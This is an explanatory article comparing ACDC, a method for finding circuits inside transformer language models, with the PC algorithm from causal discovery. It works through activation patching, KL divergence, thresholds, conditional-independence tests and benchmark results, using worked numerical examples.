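# Automated circuit discovery (ACDC) and its relation to the PC algorithm

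## What are the PC algorithm and ACDC, and why are they compared?

The PC algorithm is a statistical procedure for working out which variables in a table of data cause which others. Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour introduced it in 1991, and its name comes from their first names. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) is a procedure for finding the part of a neural network that carries out a particular behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) proposed it for transformers, the kind of network used in today's language models.

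The PC algorithm and ACDC come from different fields and are used to answer different questions, but people compare them because both start from a full graph and delete its edges. The ACDC paper does not cite the PC algorithm or mention its developers, Spirtes and Glymour.

### Causal graphs, observation and intervention

A causal graph is a diagram of what causes what. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from X to Y means that X affects Y directly. Most work in this area uses directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. Take age, height and vocabulary among schoolchildren. Children grow taller as they get older, and they also learn more words, so the graph is

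height ← age → vocabulary

with no arrow between height and vocabulary.

The taller of these children know more words, so an observer can use height to predict vocabulary. Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside and overriding whatever would normally determine it. For example, a hormone treatment that adds five centimetres to a child is an intervention on height, and it will not teach the child any words. Mistaking an observed association for the effect of an intervention can do harm in medicine. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) point out in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* that a treatment may look effective only because a hidden factor influences both who receives it and who recovers.

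Now take only the nine-year-olds. Within this group the taller children do not know more words than the shorter ones, because the one thing that tied height to vocabulary no longer varies. Height and vocabulary are then conditionally independent given age. In general, X and Y are conditionally independent given a set of variables S when

P(Y | X, S) = P(Y | S),

that is, when X tells nothing more about Y once S is known. The set S can hold several variables or none at all.

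A causal graph implies a particular pattern of conditional independences, so researchers can reason backwards from the independences in a dataset to the graph behind them. They call this causal discovery. For example, if height and vocabulary are independent given age, the data give no reason to draw an arrow between them.

Observation still leaves some causal questions open. The graph height → age → vocabulary implies the same independence as the correct graph, so no test of conditional independence on these three variables can tell the two apart. An intervention could, because if height caused age, the hormone treatment would make children older. Common sense is enough to choose between the graphs here, but it helps much less with the genes and proteins that biologists study using these methods.

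### How a transformer becomes a graph

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes the information at each position separately. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model used throughout this literature, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

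Drawn as a computational graph, the network has these components as its nodes, and a directed edge runs from one component to another wherever the output of the first feeds into the second. One might expect edges only between neighbouring layers. Transformers have many more, and the reason is what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream: a running total to which every component adds its output and from which every later component reads. The input to a component v is therefore a sum,

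input(v) = Σ output(u),

where u ranges over the token embeddings and all the components that come before v. The contribution of a head in layer 2 is still one of the terms when an MLP in layer 10 reads the total. Each term in the sum is an edge.

The number of edges grows quickly under this rule. GPT-2 Small has 11,611 edges if the embeddings count as one node and the final output as another. Conmy and colleagues usually divide the model more finely by separating each attention head's query, key and value inputs, which gives about 32,000 edges. The query and key together determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value determines what information it moves. Researchers can go further and give each neuron or each token position its own node, but they then have a larger graph to search.

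A model's parameter count is a poor guide to the number of edges in its graph. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which still uses ACDC as its main tool, reports about 81,000 edges for the language model Pythia-410m and only about 10,000 for Pythia-1b, which has more parameters but fewer layers and heads.

The edges of a computational graph follow from the network's design, so researchers don't have to infer which edges exist, only which ones matter for a given behaviour.

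### Circuits, patching and KL divergence

A circuit is a subgraph of the computational graph that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, define it as a minimal subgraph that suffices for the task, whereas *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) defines it as a sparse subgraph that describes the full model's behaviour. The second definition is easier to meet in practice, because proving that a circuit is the smallest possible requires ruling out every smaller subgraph, and a graph with 32,000 edges has far too many to check.

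One example is the behaviour that Hanna and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small. Given the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" (the ACDC paper's wording), the model continues with "18", "19" or another two-digit number above 17, which is correct because a war cannot end before it begins. Hanna and colleagues measured this by adding up the probability that the model gave to end years after the start year and subtracting the probability that it gave to all the others. GPT-2 Small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts of this type, where 100% is a perfect score.

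Activation patching is the usual way to find out which components are responsible. An activation is a value that a component computes while the model processes a prompt. The researcher first runs the model on a second prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the original prompt, overwrites one activation with the stored value, and looks at how the output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, writes the importance of a set of components as

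importance = M(normal run) − M(patched run),

where M is any score computed from the model's output, such as the difference in probability above.

The second prompt, the corrupted input, should closely resemble the original but lack the behaviour under study. Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the start year to 01, giving "The war lasted from 1501 to 15". Almost any end year is acceptable after 1501. A component that normally passes on the "17" will pass on "01" instead, and the model will favour end years such as "09" that are wrong for the original prompt. A component that deals only with grammar will compute much the same value on both prompts, so patching it changes little, and an experiment with this corrupted input is unlikely to detect it.

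A researcher can also patch a single edge. The input to each component is a sum, so the researcher can replace u's term in the input to v and leave u's contribution to every other component unchanged. This let Hanna and colleagues corrupt what the layer 10 MLP sends directly to the output without changing what it sends to layer 11.

Patching is an intervention, like the hormone treatment, but it is far cleaner than any experiment on children because the researcher can repeat the identical run with one value changed. Placing corrupted values in a normal run shows which activations the behaviour needs, while placing normal values in a corrupted run shows which are enough to restore it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains this distinction in detail. ACDC places corrupted values in a normal run. Some researchers instead overwrite activations with zeros or with an average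 over many prompts. Conmy and colleagues prefer values from a corrupted input because, they argue, zeros and averages can push a network into states it would never reach on real text.

With these tools, Hanna and colleagues found a circuit in which a few attention heads pick up the start year and the last four MLPs raise the probability of later years. To test it, they gave the circuit's connections the original prompt and the rest of the model the 01 version. The score was 72.7%, not far below the full model's 81.7%. When they swapped the two inputs, the score was −36.6%.

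A score like this one works for a single task. ACDC by default uses a more general measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two whole probability distributions:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)].

Here P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities that the full model and the patched model, respectively, give to y as the next token. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the full model puts 90% of its probability on end years above 17 and 10% on the rest. A patched model with a 60–40 split then has a divergence of about 0.23 (using natural logarithms), and one with an 89–11 split has a divergence of about 0.0005. ACDC averages the divergence over a set of prompts. This measure doesn't require a list of right answers, so it applies to any task in which a model predicts the next token.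 It measures only how far the patched model's predictions have moved from the original's, regardless of whether they have become better or worse.

### Two procedures that delete edges

Conmy and colleagues observed that researchers who looked for circuits by hand tended to follow the same three steps. They chose a behaviour, with prompts and a score to measure it, decided how finely to divide the network, and then patched components and connections until only the necessary ones remained. ACDC automates the last step, which is the slowest. *MechRL* (2026) describes this step as a search over tens of thousands of edges.

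ACDC starts from the full computational graph and works backwards from the output towards the input. It patches each edge in turn with the value from the corrupted input and permanently deletes the edge if the KL divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, τ. In one run on the war prompts, which used probability difference instead of KL divergence, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. All 68 belonged to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand. This result is encouraging but partial, since Conmy and colleagues count 262 edges in their reconstruction of that circuit.

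The PC algorithm starts from a graph that joins every pair of variables in a dataset. It removes the edge between two variables if they test as independent given some set of the other variables. It then works out the direction of as many of the remaining edges as it can. With data on schoolchildren's age, height and vocabulary, it would start with a triangle and remove the edge between height and vocabulary, because the two are independent given age.

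The PC algorithm and ACDC both remove edges from a starting graph. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (2012) describes the PC algorithm's graph as being "thinned out" in this way. In its standard form, the PC algorithm tries to infer an unknown causal graph from observations alone, whereas ACDC starts with the network's complete graph and intervenes on it thousands of times. Removing an edge in the PC algorithm means concluding that there is no direct causal link between two variables. In ACDC, it means only that the behaviour under study hardly depends on that edge, which still exists in the network.

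Three years after the ACDC paper, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed earlier work on circuits and described an iterative approach as "echoing constraint-based causal discovery such as the PC algorithm". Constraint-based methods build a graph from tests of independence. The remark notes a resemblance, but Conmy and colleagues trace their idea to causal scrubbing, a 2022 method for testing hypotheses about how a network works by swapping activations between inputs.

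## How does the PC algorithm decide which edges to remove?

The PC algorithm removes the edge between two variables when it finds a set of other variables that makes them independent. The number of sets it might have to try doubles with each variable added to the dataset. With 100 variables, each pair has 2⁹⁸ possible sets, or about 3 × 10²⁹.

An earlier procedure, the SGS algorithm, searched all sets of other variables for one that made a pair independent. *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, explains that this is slow because no set makes two variables independent if they have a direct causal link, so SGS must test every set before it can keep the edge. Spirtes and Glymour developed the PC algorithm to address this problem. They had a version by 1990 and published it in 1991 in *An Algorithm for Fast Recovery of Sparse Causal Graphs*, where "sparse" means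 having few edges. According to *PC — Peter–Clark Algorithm*, a manual page for the causal discovery program Tetrad, their 1993 book with Scheines added clearer assumptions and proofs of correctness.

The PC algorithm runs fewer tests by trying small conditioning sets before large ones. It also draws each set only from the current neighbours of one of the two variables being tested, meaning the variables that still share an edge with it.

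### An example with four variables

Suppose a researcher records the rainfall, the fertiliser used, the size of the harvest and the hours spent transporting it for each of 100 fields. The true causal graph, which the algorithm has to recover, is

rain → harvest ← fertiliser
harvest → transport

Pests also affect the harvest and breakdowns affect the transport time, but nobody has recorded either, so both act as noise. The correlations below are invented but close to what a simple linear model with this graph would produce.

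The algorithm needs a way to test conditional independence. A common choice is the partial correlation, which measures how strongly X and Y are still correlated after allowing for their linear relationships with the variables in S. For a single variable Z it is

r(X,Y | Z) = [r(X,Y) − r(X,Z) r(Y,Z)] / √[(1 − r(X,Z)²)(1 − r(Y,Z)²)],

and for larger sets one applies the same formula repeatedly, bringing in one variable at a time. If the variables have a joint normal distribution, a partial correlation of zero is equivalent to conditional independence.

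In the sample, rain and transport have a correlation of 0.54. Rain and harvest have a correlation of 0.60, and harvest and transport one of 0.87. The partial correlation of rain and transport given harvest is therefore

(0.54 − 0.60 × 0.87) / √[(1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.87²)] = 0.046.

A sample will almost never give exactly zero, even when the variables are independent, so the algorithm has to judge whether 0.046 is close enough. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, use Fisher's z-transform for this:

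z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],
test statistic = √(n − |S| − 3) × |z|,

where n is the number of observations and |S| is the number of variables in S. If X and Y are independent given S, the statistic exceeds 1.96 in only about 5% of samples. The algorithm deletes the edge if the statistic is 1.96 or less. For rain and transport given harvest, z is 0.046 and the square root of 96 is 9.80, which gives a statistic of 0.45. The edge goes.

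### Removing the edges

The algorithm starts with all six possible edges and no arrows. The table shows every test it then runs, leaving out exact repeats.

| Pair | Given | Partial correlation | Statistic | Edge |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| rain, fertiliser | nothing | 0.08 | 0.79 | deleted |
| rain, harvest | nothing | 0.60 | 6.83 | kept |
| rain, transport | nothing | 0.54 | 5.95 | kept |
| fertiliser, harvest | nothing | 0.55 | 6.09 | kept |
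| fertiliser, transport | nothing | 0.44 | 4.65 | kept |
| harvest, transport | nothing | 0.87 | 13.13 | kept |
| rain, harvest | transport | 0.31 | 3.18 | kept |
| rain, transport | harvest | 0.05 | 0.45 | deleted |
| fertiliser, harvest | transport | 0.38 | 3.89 | kept |
| fertiliser, transport | harvest | −0.09 | 0.92 | deleted |
| rain, harvest | fertiliser | 0.67 | 7.91 | kept |
| fertiliser, harvest | rain | 0.63 | 7.26 | kept |
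| harvest, transport | rain | 0.81 | 11.07 | kept |
| harvest, transport | fertiliser | 0.84 | 11.88 | kept |
| rain, harvest | fertiliser, transport | 0.43 | 4.52 | kept |
| fertiliser, harvest | rain, transport | 0.48 | 5.06 | kept |
| harvest, transport | rain, fertiliser | 0.75 | 9.47 | kept |

The first six tests condition on no other variables, so they are ordinary tests of correlation. Only rain and fertiliser turn out to be independent, so the algorithm deletes the edge between them.

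The algorithm then tries conditioning sets of one variable. Rain's remaining neighbours are harvest and transport, so it tests whether rain and transport are independent given harvest. It finds that they are and deletes the edge between them immediately, so it never tests that pair given fertiliser. It removes the edge between fertiliser and transport in the same way.

This leaves three edges, all connected to harvest. The algorithm then moves on to sets of two variables. Only harvest has enough neighbours to supply them, and these tests remove none of the three edges. No variable has enough neighbours for a set of three, so the search stops after 17 of the 24 possible tests. The saving is small here but becomes very large in bigger graphs.

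The algorithm also records the set that led to each deletion, called the pair's separating set. The separating set is empty for rain and fertiliser, and it is {harvest} for both rain and transport and fertiliser and transport.

### Working out the directions

The three remaining edges have no arrows yet. Statisticians call such a graph the skeleton. To find directions, the algorithm looks for pairs of variables that share a neighbour but have no edge between them, such as rain and fertiliser, which are both connected to harvest.

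If harvest had caused both, or had been a step on the way from one to the other, rain and fertiliser would generally have been correlated, and the algorithm would have needed harvest in the separating set to make them independent. But their separating set is empty. The only remaining possibility is that both arrows point into harvest:

rain → harvest ← fertiliser.

A variable with two arrows pointing into it in this way is a collider. Holding a collider fixed can make two independent variables dependent. Rain and fertiliser are independent across all fields, but among fields with the same harvest, a dry field has probably had more fertiliser. In this sample, their partial correlation given harvest is −0.37. The algorithm marks a shared neighbour of two variables as a collider if that neighbour is not in their separating set. Harvest is in the separating set for rain and transport, so it is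 not a collider between them.

The edge between harvest and transport still needs a direction. An arrow from transport to harvest would create a collider between rain and transport, which the algorithm has just ruled out, so the arrow must run from harvest to transport. This is the first of three rules known as Meek's rules. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* gives all three:

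- If X → Y, Y – Z has no arrow, and X and Z have no edge between them, then Y → Z. Otherwise Y would be a new collider.
- If X → Z → Y and X – Y has no arrow, then X → Y. Otherwise the graph would contain a cycle.
- If X – Y has no arrow, X – Z → Y and X – W → Y, and Z and W have no edge between them, then X → Y. An arrow from Y to X would force Z and W to point into X as well in order to avoid cycles, and X would become a new collider.

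The algorithm applies these rules until none adds another arrow. The 1993 book contained only the first two and warned that the output could leave out some arrows that the independences implied.

The farming example ends with every edge correctly directed, which is more than the PC algorithm can usually manage. With the data on schoolchildren, it would find the skeleton

height – age – vocabulary

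and stop, because the data cannot distinguish between the three graphs in which age is not a collider. The PC algorithm returns all three as a single graph with undirected edges. In general its output represents a whole class of graphs that have the same skeleton and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no edge between them. These graphs imply exactly the same independences. An edge in the output has an arrow if every graph in the class agrees on its direction.

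Mistaken tests can produce arrows that contradict each other. *High dimensional sparse covariance estimation via directed acyclic graphs* (2009) describes samples in which two colliders require opposite arrows on the same edge. The paper's method keeps one collider and discards the other, so the result can depend on the order of the tests.

### What α controls

The cut-off of 1.96 comes from the significance level, α, which is 0.05 in the example. α is the accepted rate of wrongly rejecting independence in a single test. A smaller α raises the cut-off, so the algorithm usually deletes more edges.

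The algorithm deletes an edge when a test fails to detect dependence, and a test can easily miss a real dependence when there are few observations. For example, if the researcher sets α to 0.001, the cut-off becomes 3.29. The statistic for rain and harvest given transport is 3.18, so the algorithm deletes their edge, even though rain affects the harvest and the two have a correlation of 0.60. It also deletes the edge between rain and transport, as before, which leaves rain with no edges. The collider disappears, and the two remaining edges lose their arrows. Spirtes and colleagues report several real datasets for which the algorithm's output left clearly correlated variables disconnected.

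The significance level α is also not the chance that the final graph contains a mistake. A search may involve thousands of tests, and the probability that at least one goes wrong can be much higher than 5%. But some mistakes are harmless. If two variables are independent given several sets, the algorithm can miss the independence on one set and find it on the next. Spirtes and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the error rates by simulation.

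Kalisch and Bühlmann simulated random graphs of 30 variables and varied α from 0.001 to 0.3. With 20 observations per graph, raising α increased the share of true edges found from 6.5% to 15.1% but lowered the share of reported edges that were correct from 80% to 68%. With 5,000 observations, α made much less difference, and the algorithm found only 25% of the true edges at the lowest setting and 28% at the highest. Kalisch and Bühlmann conclude that the algorithm is "rather insensitive" to α, which seems fair for the larger samples.

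### The assumptions and what they guarantee

Even perfect tests would reveal only independences. To get from these to causes, the PC algorithm relies on several assumptions.

Under the causal Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything except its direct and indirect effects, given its direct causes. For instance, once the harvest is known, rainfall provides no further information about transport time. Causal faithfulness is the converse requirement that every independence in the data follows from the graph. It would fail if rainfall helped the harvest by one route and damaged it equally by another, because rainfall and the harvest would then look unrelated.

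The algorithm also assumes that the graph has no cycles. A farmer who spends the money from a good harvest on more fertiliser creates a feedback loop, which the graph can represent only if each year's harvest and fertiliser are separate variables. The causal relations must also be the same for every field.

Finally, the PC algorithm requires that the recorded variables have no hidden common causes. Spirtes and colleagues give the example of an imaginary chemist who knows that reagent A produces an intermediate, C, which then produces D. Unknown to him, impurities in his reagents also contribute to both C and D. He suspects that A also produces D directly, and when he finds that A and D are still correlated given C, he wrongly concludes that it does. C is a collider between A and the impurities, so A and the impurities become correlated given C, just as rain and fertiliser do given the harvest.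 Because the impurities also affect D, A and D are correlated given C as well. The PC algorithm would make the chemist's mistake and draw an edge from A to D. Spirtes and colleagues developed another procedure, Fast Causal Inference (FCI), for data with hidden causes.

They concede that these assumptions often fail in practice but argue that most causal models in medicine and the social sciences need equally strong ones. If the assumptions hold and every independence test gives the correct result, the algorithm recovers the true skeleton and, if it applies all three of Meek's rules, every arrow that the independences can determine.

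The proof that the algorithm finds the correct skeleton is fairly simple. The algorithm never deletes a true edge, because under causal faithfulness two directly linked variables are dependent given every set of other variables. It deletes every false edge because, in a directed acyclic graph, two variables with no direct link are always independent given the direct causes of one of them. Those direct causes are still among that variable's neighbours, since the algorithm has deleted no true edges, so it eventually tests that set and deletes the false edge if it hasn't already done so using another set.

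With real data the tests do make mistakes, so the best one can hope for is that the mistakes disappear as the sample grows. Kalisch and Bühlmann proved this for the skeleton when the data have a normal distribution. Their theorem covers datasets with many more variables than observations. It allows the number of variables to grow as fast as any fixed power of the sample size n, provided that

- the largest number of neighbours grows no faster than n^(1−b), for some b between 0 and 1 (1 included), and
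- the partial correlations that are not zero stay clear of ±1 and shrink towards zero no faster than n^(−d), for some d between 0 and b/2.

The probability of any mistake in the skeleton then falls towards zero at least as fast as exp(−Cn^(1−2d)), up to a constant factor, where C is a positive constant. The proof adds up the error probabilities of all the tests the algorithm might run. The number of tests may be huge, but the chance of error in each one falls fast enough that the sum still goes to zero.

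The theorem also requires α to shrink as the sample grows. If α stayed at 0.05, each test of a true independence would still wrongly reject it about 5% of the time, however large the sample. The α used in the proof depends on the smallest nonzero partial correlation, which researchers do not know in practice. As a rule of thumb, Spirtes and colleagues suggest that an α of 0.2 for samples below 100 and 0.1 for samples between 100 and 300 may work better than the usual 0.05.

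### Why the cost depends on the number of neighbours

The PC algorithm deletes an edge as soon as one test finds its two variables independent given some set of their neighbours, but it keeps an edge only after testing every such set. Harvest has two neighbours besides rain, which give four possible sets, including the empty one, so the edge between rain and harvest needed four tests. A variable with 20 other neighbours would need about a million tests for each of its edges.

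If a graph has p variables and none has more than q neighbours, Spirtes and colleagues show that the number of tests is at most

p(p − 1) × [C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, q)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For 100 variables, this comes to about 49 million tests if q is 2 and 1.6 billion if q is 3. The true number is usually far smaller. Kalisch and Bühlmann could still run the algorithm on graphs in which some variables had 30 neighbours, and *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) considers it practical for thousands of variables if the graph is sparse.

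Many neighbours also make the tests less reliable, because the algorithm has to use larger conditioning sets. In Fisher's test, each extra variable in S has the same effect as losing one observation. The problem is much worse for categorical data, where the test compares counts within every combination of values. To test two variables given 35 others that each take three values, the algorithm would have to divide the data among 3³⁵ combinations, or about 5 × 10¹⁶, and nearly all of them would be empty. Spirtes and colleagues found in simulations that the PC algorithm rarely added false edges, but when variables had five neighbours on average, it missed more than 30% of the true ones, even with 5,000 observations.

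## How does ACDC decide which edges to remove?

ACDC replaces the value an edge carries with a corrupted one, and removes the edge if this moves the model's predictions away from the original by less than a chosen amount. It tests each edge once and never reverses a decision. It therefore needs at most about 32,000 tests for GPT-2 Small, one per edge, whereas the PC algorithm may need millions for a graph of 100 variables.

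### The algorithm line by line

The researcher supplies a computational graph G, a set of prompts, a corrupted input for each prompt and a threshold τ. The algorithm keeps track of a current circuit, H, and goes through these steps:

1. Let H be the whole of G.
2. Sort the nodes in reverse topological order, so that the output comes first and every component comes before the components that feed into it.
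3. Take each node v in this order.
4. Take each parent of v in turn, meaning each component w with an edge into v.
5. Remove the edge w → v from H temporarily and call the result H_new.
6. Check whether D(G‖H_new) − D(G‖H) < τ.
7. If so, replace H with H_new, which makes the deletion permanent. If not, leave H as it was.
8. Return H once every node has had its turn.

D(G‖H) is the KL divergence, averaged over the prompts, between the full model's predictions and its predictions when only the edges in H carry their normal values.

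To remove an edge from w to v, ACDC patches it by replacing w's term in the input to v with its value from the corrupted input. It also keeps every previously deleted edge patched. Each test therefore measures how much an edge matters to the remaining circuit, which can differ from how much it matters in the intact model.

Take a very small network with token embeddings, one attention head, one MLP and an output, and suppose that it can complete the war prompts. It has six edges. With invented numbers and a τ of 0.05, a run might go like this:

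| Edge tested | Divergence before | Divergence without the edge | Rise | Edge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| MLP → output | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | kept |
| head → output | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | deleted |
| embeddings → output | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | deleted |
| head → MLP | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.80 | kept |
| embeddings → MLP | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 | deleted |
| embeddings → head | 0.07 | 1.10 | 1.03 | kept |

The circuit that remains is

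embeddings → head → MLP → output.

The circuit's divergence from the full model is 0.07, which is more than τ. The threshold limits how much each deletion can increase the divergence but not the total increase, so small increases can add up. Some deletions lower the divergence, and ACDC always accepts those.

Because ACDC works backwards from the output, it can remove whole branches that no longer affect the predictions. Once a component has lost all its outgoing edges, deleting its incoming edges doesn't change the divergence at all, so ACDC deletes those too.

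A component may also keep an outgoing edge but lose every incoming one. It then computes its output entirely from corrupted values, so its output matches the stored corrupted output and removing the outgoing edge has no effect. Conmy and colleagues removed such edges from the circuit in their main example. With zero ablation, removing them could change the circuit's output, because a component that receives only zeros can still produce a nonzero output.

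The test in step 6 comes from causal scrubbing, in which a researcher swaps activations wherever a hypothesis about the network implies the swap should not matter. Conmy and colleagues describe each H as a simple hypothesis of this type, that the edges in H matter and the others do not. ACDC moves to the smaller hypothesis whenever it is not much worse than the current one.

Causal scrubbing can also test claims about what information a component represents, which ACDC cannot do. But it requires a lot of computation for complicated hypotheses, because it may have to treat every path through the network separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially. ACDC tests many hypotheses, but each test is quick.

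### Why the default score is KL divergence

ACDC can use a task metric instead of KL divergence. Let F be any score for which lower values are better. The condition for deleting an edge becomes

F(H_new) − F(H) < τ,

and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. The paper's appendix prints the two terms on the left in the opposite order, but this must be a slip, since ACDC would then delete the very edges whose removal did the most harm.

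One common task metric is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting its scores into probabilities. If the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong answer's by d, the model gives the right answer e^d times as much probability as the wrong one. Researchers want the logit difference to be high, so F is its negative.

Conmy and colleagues tried this on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which GPT-2 Small has to name the person who receives something. In one prompt, John and Mary go to a shop, and the text breaks off after "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the right answer is "John". The corrupted input uses three unrelated names (Alice and Bob go to the shop, and Charlie gives the milk away), so it gives no reason to prefer John to Mary. The full model's logit difference between the right and wrong names averages 4.11, which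 makes the right name about 61 times as likely.

A procedure that maximises the logit difference can produce a circuit that scores higher than the model it is supposed to explain, because it discards components that push the model away from the right answer. In ACDC runs that maximised this metric, the logit difference reached values as high as 7. Subnetwork Probing, a competing method, produced circuits with a logit difference of 20, which would make "John" about 485 million times as likely as "Mary". GPT-2 Small does not produce odds like that, so these circuits describe it poorly.

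An obvious remedy is to aim for the full model's score instead of the highest one. ACDC would then delete an edge if

|F(H_new) − F(G)| − |F(H) − F(G)| < τ.

Conmy and colleagues found this unstable. In one early run, the circuit's logit difference swung between about 1.5 and 5.0, so whether ACDC removed an edge could depend on when it tested that edge. For example, suppose that deleting an edge lowers the logit difference by 0.8. If the circuit is at 5.0, the deletion brings it closer to the model's 4.11, and ACDC removes the edge. If the circuit is at 3.5, the same deletion takes it further away, and ACDC keeps the edge as long as τ is below 0.8.

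They also considered deleting an edge only if the score changed little in either direction:

|F(H_new) − F(H)| < τ.

In principle, this keeps ACDC from removing components that work against the right answer, but Conmy and colleagues could not solve the problem this way in practice.

With KL divergence, a circuit can't outscore the model, because the best it can do is reproduce the model's predictions exactly. A circuit scores badly if it is either far too confident about John or not confident enough. Conmy and colleagues described KL divergence as the least flawed of the scores they tried.

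### How the threshold changes the circuit

A higher τ lets ACDC delete more edges. The docstring task is a clear example. In this task, a small four-layer, attention-only transformer must name a function's next argument in a Python docstring, for example "shape" and not "size" or "files". The corrupted inputs use random argument names.

Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak had already studied this behaviour by hand. They identified eight important heads and suggested which connections between them mattered, but they lacked the software to test individual edges. Conmy and colleagues reconstructed the suggested circuit and compared it with three ACDC runs:

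| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC with KL divergence, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC with logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC with KL divergence, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| The eight heads with all their connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| The circuit suggested by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

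With τ at 0.095, ACDC kept 34 edges and came close to the circuit that Heimersheim and Janiak had suggested. It kept five of their eight heads. Of the three it left out, two were irrelevant to these prompts and the third had only a supporting role. ACDC also found where another head fitted into the circuit. Heimersheim and Janiak had added that head to improve performance but didn't know how it connected to the rest.

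But the logit difference of this circuit is negative, so on average it gives a wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The same is true of the circuit suggested by hand. With τ at 0.005, ACDC found a circuit that completes the task and includes the missing supporting head, but it has more than seven times as many edges. A researcher would therefore choose the higher threshold to match the earlier work, or the lower one to find a circuit that can do the task.

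These runs also show how weakly τ limits the total divergence. Each deletion adds less than τ, so the final divergence must be less than τ multiplied by the number of deletions. With τ at 0.095 and 1,343 deletions, that limit is nearly 128. The actual divergence was 1.2, so researchers have to measure it rather than infer it from τ. Thresholds for different scores are also not comparable, because a rise of 0.067 in KL divergence and a fall of 0.067 in logit difference are changes in different quantities.

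The IOI results followed a similar pattern. In the main run, with a τ of 0.0575, ACDC kept nine attention heads, all among the 26 that an earlier study found by hand. With a τ of 0.00398 and a finer graph, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges. This larger circuit included more of the earlier study's heads, but also several that the study had not reported. Those extra heads could be ACDC's mistakes or parts of the circuit that the study missed.

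### How the prompts and the nodes change the circuit

The researcher must also choose the prompts, and later work found that this choice can change which edges survive. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC on a copying task in which a model sees a sequence of tokens, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to supply the next token. The experiment varied how common the tokens were in the model's training data and ran ACDC three times for each condition.

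Prompts made of rare tokens led to larger circuits. Even repeated runs with equally common tokens gave different sets of edges, although the resulting circuits could largely be used interchangeably. The paper attributes this to networks often having several routes for the same computation. ACDC has to keep one route but can delete the others, and a small difference between prompts may determine which one it keeps.

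The result also depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. Heimersheim and Janiak examined each head separately at every token position and found one head that did two jobs at different positions. To save time, Conmy and colleagues treated each head's activity at all positions together, so their docstring circuits could not separate the two jobs.

They did separate positions in another experiment, on prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "he". ACDC's circuit passed information about the name through the position of the word "is". An MLP at that position had more incoming connections than any other node in the graph. A circuit that merged all the positions would have included the MLP but not shown that "is" had a special role.

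### Measuring ACDC against known circuits

Conmy and colleagues wanted to know how well ACDC recovered circuits that researchers had already found. They treated each known circuit as the right answer and calculated two rates:

- the true positive rate, which is the share of the known circuit's edges that ACDC keeps, and
- the false positive rate, which is the share of all other edges that ACDC keeps.

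The run on the war prompts had a true positive rate of 68/262, or 26%, and a false positive rate of zero. A lower τ would usually raise both.

Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for many values of τ gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUC) summarises it in one number. An AUC of 1 means some threshold perfectly separates the circuit's edges from the rest, and choosing edges at random would give about 0.5.

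A method can have a high AUC and still include many wrong edges. The known IOI circuit has 1,041 edges out of 32,923, so a false positive rate of 1% would add about 319 edges that do not belong to it.

The following AUCs for ACDC come from version 4 of the paper. Greater-Than is the task with the war prompts.

| Task | Score | Replacement values | AUC |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | corrupted input | 0.853 |
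| Greater-Than | probability difference | corrupted input | 0.461 |
| IOI | KL divergence | corrupted input | 0.869 |
| IOI | logit difference | corrupted input | 0.589 |
| IOI | KL divergence | zeros | 0.539 |
| tracr, proportion | distance from the right answer | zeros | 1.000 |
| tracr, reversal | distance from the right answer | zeros | 1.000 |

When ACDC used a task metric instead of KL divergence, its performance fell from good to roughly chance on Greater-Than, and most of the way to chance on IOI. The run that kept 68 correct edges used probability difference, which had an AUC of 0.461. That run looks much better than that AUC because it used a single threshold, at which ACDC kept few edges. The AUC also covers the lower thresholds ACDC would need to find the other 194 correct edges.

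On IOI, replacing activations with zeros (zero ablation) reduced the AUC from 0.869 to 0.539, a slightly larger drop than changing the score caused. Zero ablation also made the docstring results much worse. With logit difference as the score and τ at 0.067, it gave a circuit with 177 edges, a KL divergence of 3.35 and a logit difference of about −2.9. The run with corrupted inputs in the earlier table gave a circuit with only 98 edges and did better on both KL divergence and logit difference.

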